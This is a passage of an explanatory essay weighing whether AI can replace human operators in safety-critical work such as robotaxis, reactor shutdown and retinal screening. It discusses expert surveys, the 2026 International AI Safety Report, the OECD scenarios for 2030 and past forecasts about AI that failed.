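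He concludes that in many safety-critical settings it may make more sense to avoid general-purpose AI and build simpler models that engineers can analyse. On this view, a breakthrough in abstraction could make matters worse if it produced a system that did more things in less predictable ways.

The systems that already work without an operator, such as reactor shutdown and retinal screening, fit Dobbe's advice well, but robotaxis fit it less well. Their makers built them for one job, but recognising everything that might appear on a street takes large neural networks, and no one has a simple model that does it. The advice is therefore most useful where a simple system can do the whole job, or where engineers can put a simple safeguard around a complicated one. Beyond keeping the operator, it doesn't cover what to do about a job that nobody can simplify.

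### What surveys of experts measure

The Decoder reports that 76 percent of respondents to an AAAI survey thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. AAAI ran the survey for its panel report, published in March 2025.

The survey had 475 respondents. Two-thirds worked mainly in universities, 19 percent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55 percent answered those on reasoning, 31 percent those on robots and other embodied AI, and 36 percent those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the questions on AGI drew a similar share, the 76 percent would be about 110 to 200 people, who had probably chosen the topic because they had views on it.

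The question also differs from the one that matters for safety-critical work, because it was about general intelligence, which a driverless train does not need. And it was about scaling up, so a respondent could doubt that scaling would be enough and still expect ordinary engineering to produce a safe robotaxi. Respondents answered before most of the gains on ARC-AGI-2 and all of the gains on ARC-AGI-3.

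Other answers in the AAAI survey are more relevant. Around 60 percent of respondents to the questions on trustworthiness, which includes robustness, disagreed that either trustworthiness or factual accuracy would soon be solved. Almost as many agreed that trustworthiness is ill-defined as currently formulated, which makes it hard to say what solving it would involve. As important research for improving trustworthiness, 77 percent chose new kinds of neural network (LeCun's kind of remedy) and 61 percent chose replacing neural networks with models that people can understand (Dobbe's), so many respondents evidently wanted both.

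Respondents to the questions on reasoning leaned towards Marcus's view. About 62 percent thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. It is not obvious how to measure that share. For Astra, one would have to decide whether a program that a neural network writes for itself counts as symbolic.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues says that human verification of AI outputs remains necessary in high-stakes settings such as medicine and finance. More than 100 experts contributed, but the writing team decided on the content and the advisory panel gave only technical feedback, so the statement is not necessarily the contributors' unanimous view. The report covers general-purpose AI, so its conclusion does not apply to a program built only to screen retinas.

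A survey cannot establish that a breakthrough is necessary, because researchers know which methods have failed so far but have no special knowledge of untried ones. A better survey would specify a job, an operating domain and an acceptable rate of harm, and have respondents estimate when a system will meet that rate without an operator. The respondents should include both AI researchers and the engineers who build and approve such systems.

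### Forecasts to 2030

Many forecasts extrapolate the length of tasks that AI can complete. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents might complete software projects lasting several days by the end of the decade. Their projection assumes a success rate of 80 percent, which they say is probably too low for many professional settings. They also say that reaching a rate high enough for real use may require innovations. A forecast of longer tasks at the same success rate is little help in predicting when a system will fail only once in 10,000 demands.

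The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, worked with them on four scenarios for 2030, all of which it considers plausible.

| Progress by 2030 | Learning on the job | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | No robust ability to learn new skills | Not robust in changing surroundings |
| Slows | No robust ability to learn new skills | Only in controlled places such as factories |
| Continues | To some extent | Some tasks outside controlled places |
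| Accelerates | Seamless | Complex tasks in many industries |

Even in the fastest scenario, AI still largely lags behind people at physical tasks unless it was built for the specific task. Similarly, the machines that replace operators today each do one job in one domain. The scenarios differ much more on whether a single general system could do many such jobs.

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect autonomous vehicles to still be in limited use in 2030. Their reasons include public resistance, missing infrastructure and opposition from regulators. A breakthrough in abstraction would not directly remove any of these obstacles. In medicine, too, a program that matches doctors' accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration into clinics and training. If a job still has a human operator in 2030, that would therefore be poor evidence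 that the machine could not do it.

AI might also speed up the research that produces a breakthrough. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20 percent that progress equal to that of 2018 to 2024 would soon take only two years. Experienced general forecasters gave 8 percent. Faster research would not reduce the millions of miles of driving needed to show that a car is safe.

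### Predictions that failed

Optimists have repeatedly overestimated AI in safety-critical work. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla started a small service in 2025, with an employee in each car. Cummings also cites IBM's Watson, which won a television quiz and then failed as an adviser on cancer treatment.

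Hinton was closer to right about AI's accuracy than about radiologists' employment. CheXpert outperformed most of the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, but it could do only part of their job.

Sceptics have been wrong too, most often about what AI would be able to do. Cummings did not foresee how soon driverless taxis would work on city streets. The AAAI panel recalls that, five years before its report, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of steering a leading AI system with plain English instructions. Forecasters in one study gave even odds that by 2030 AI would solve 75 percent of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra had solved 98 percent of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier.
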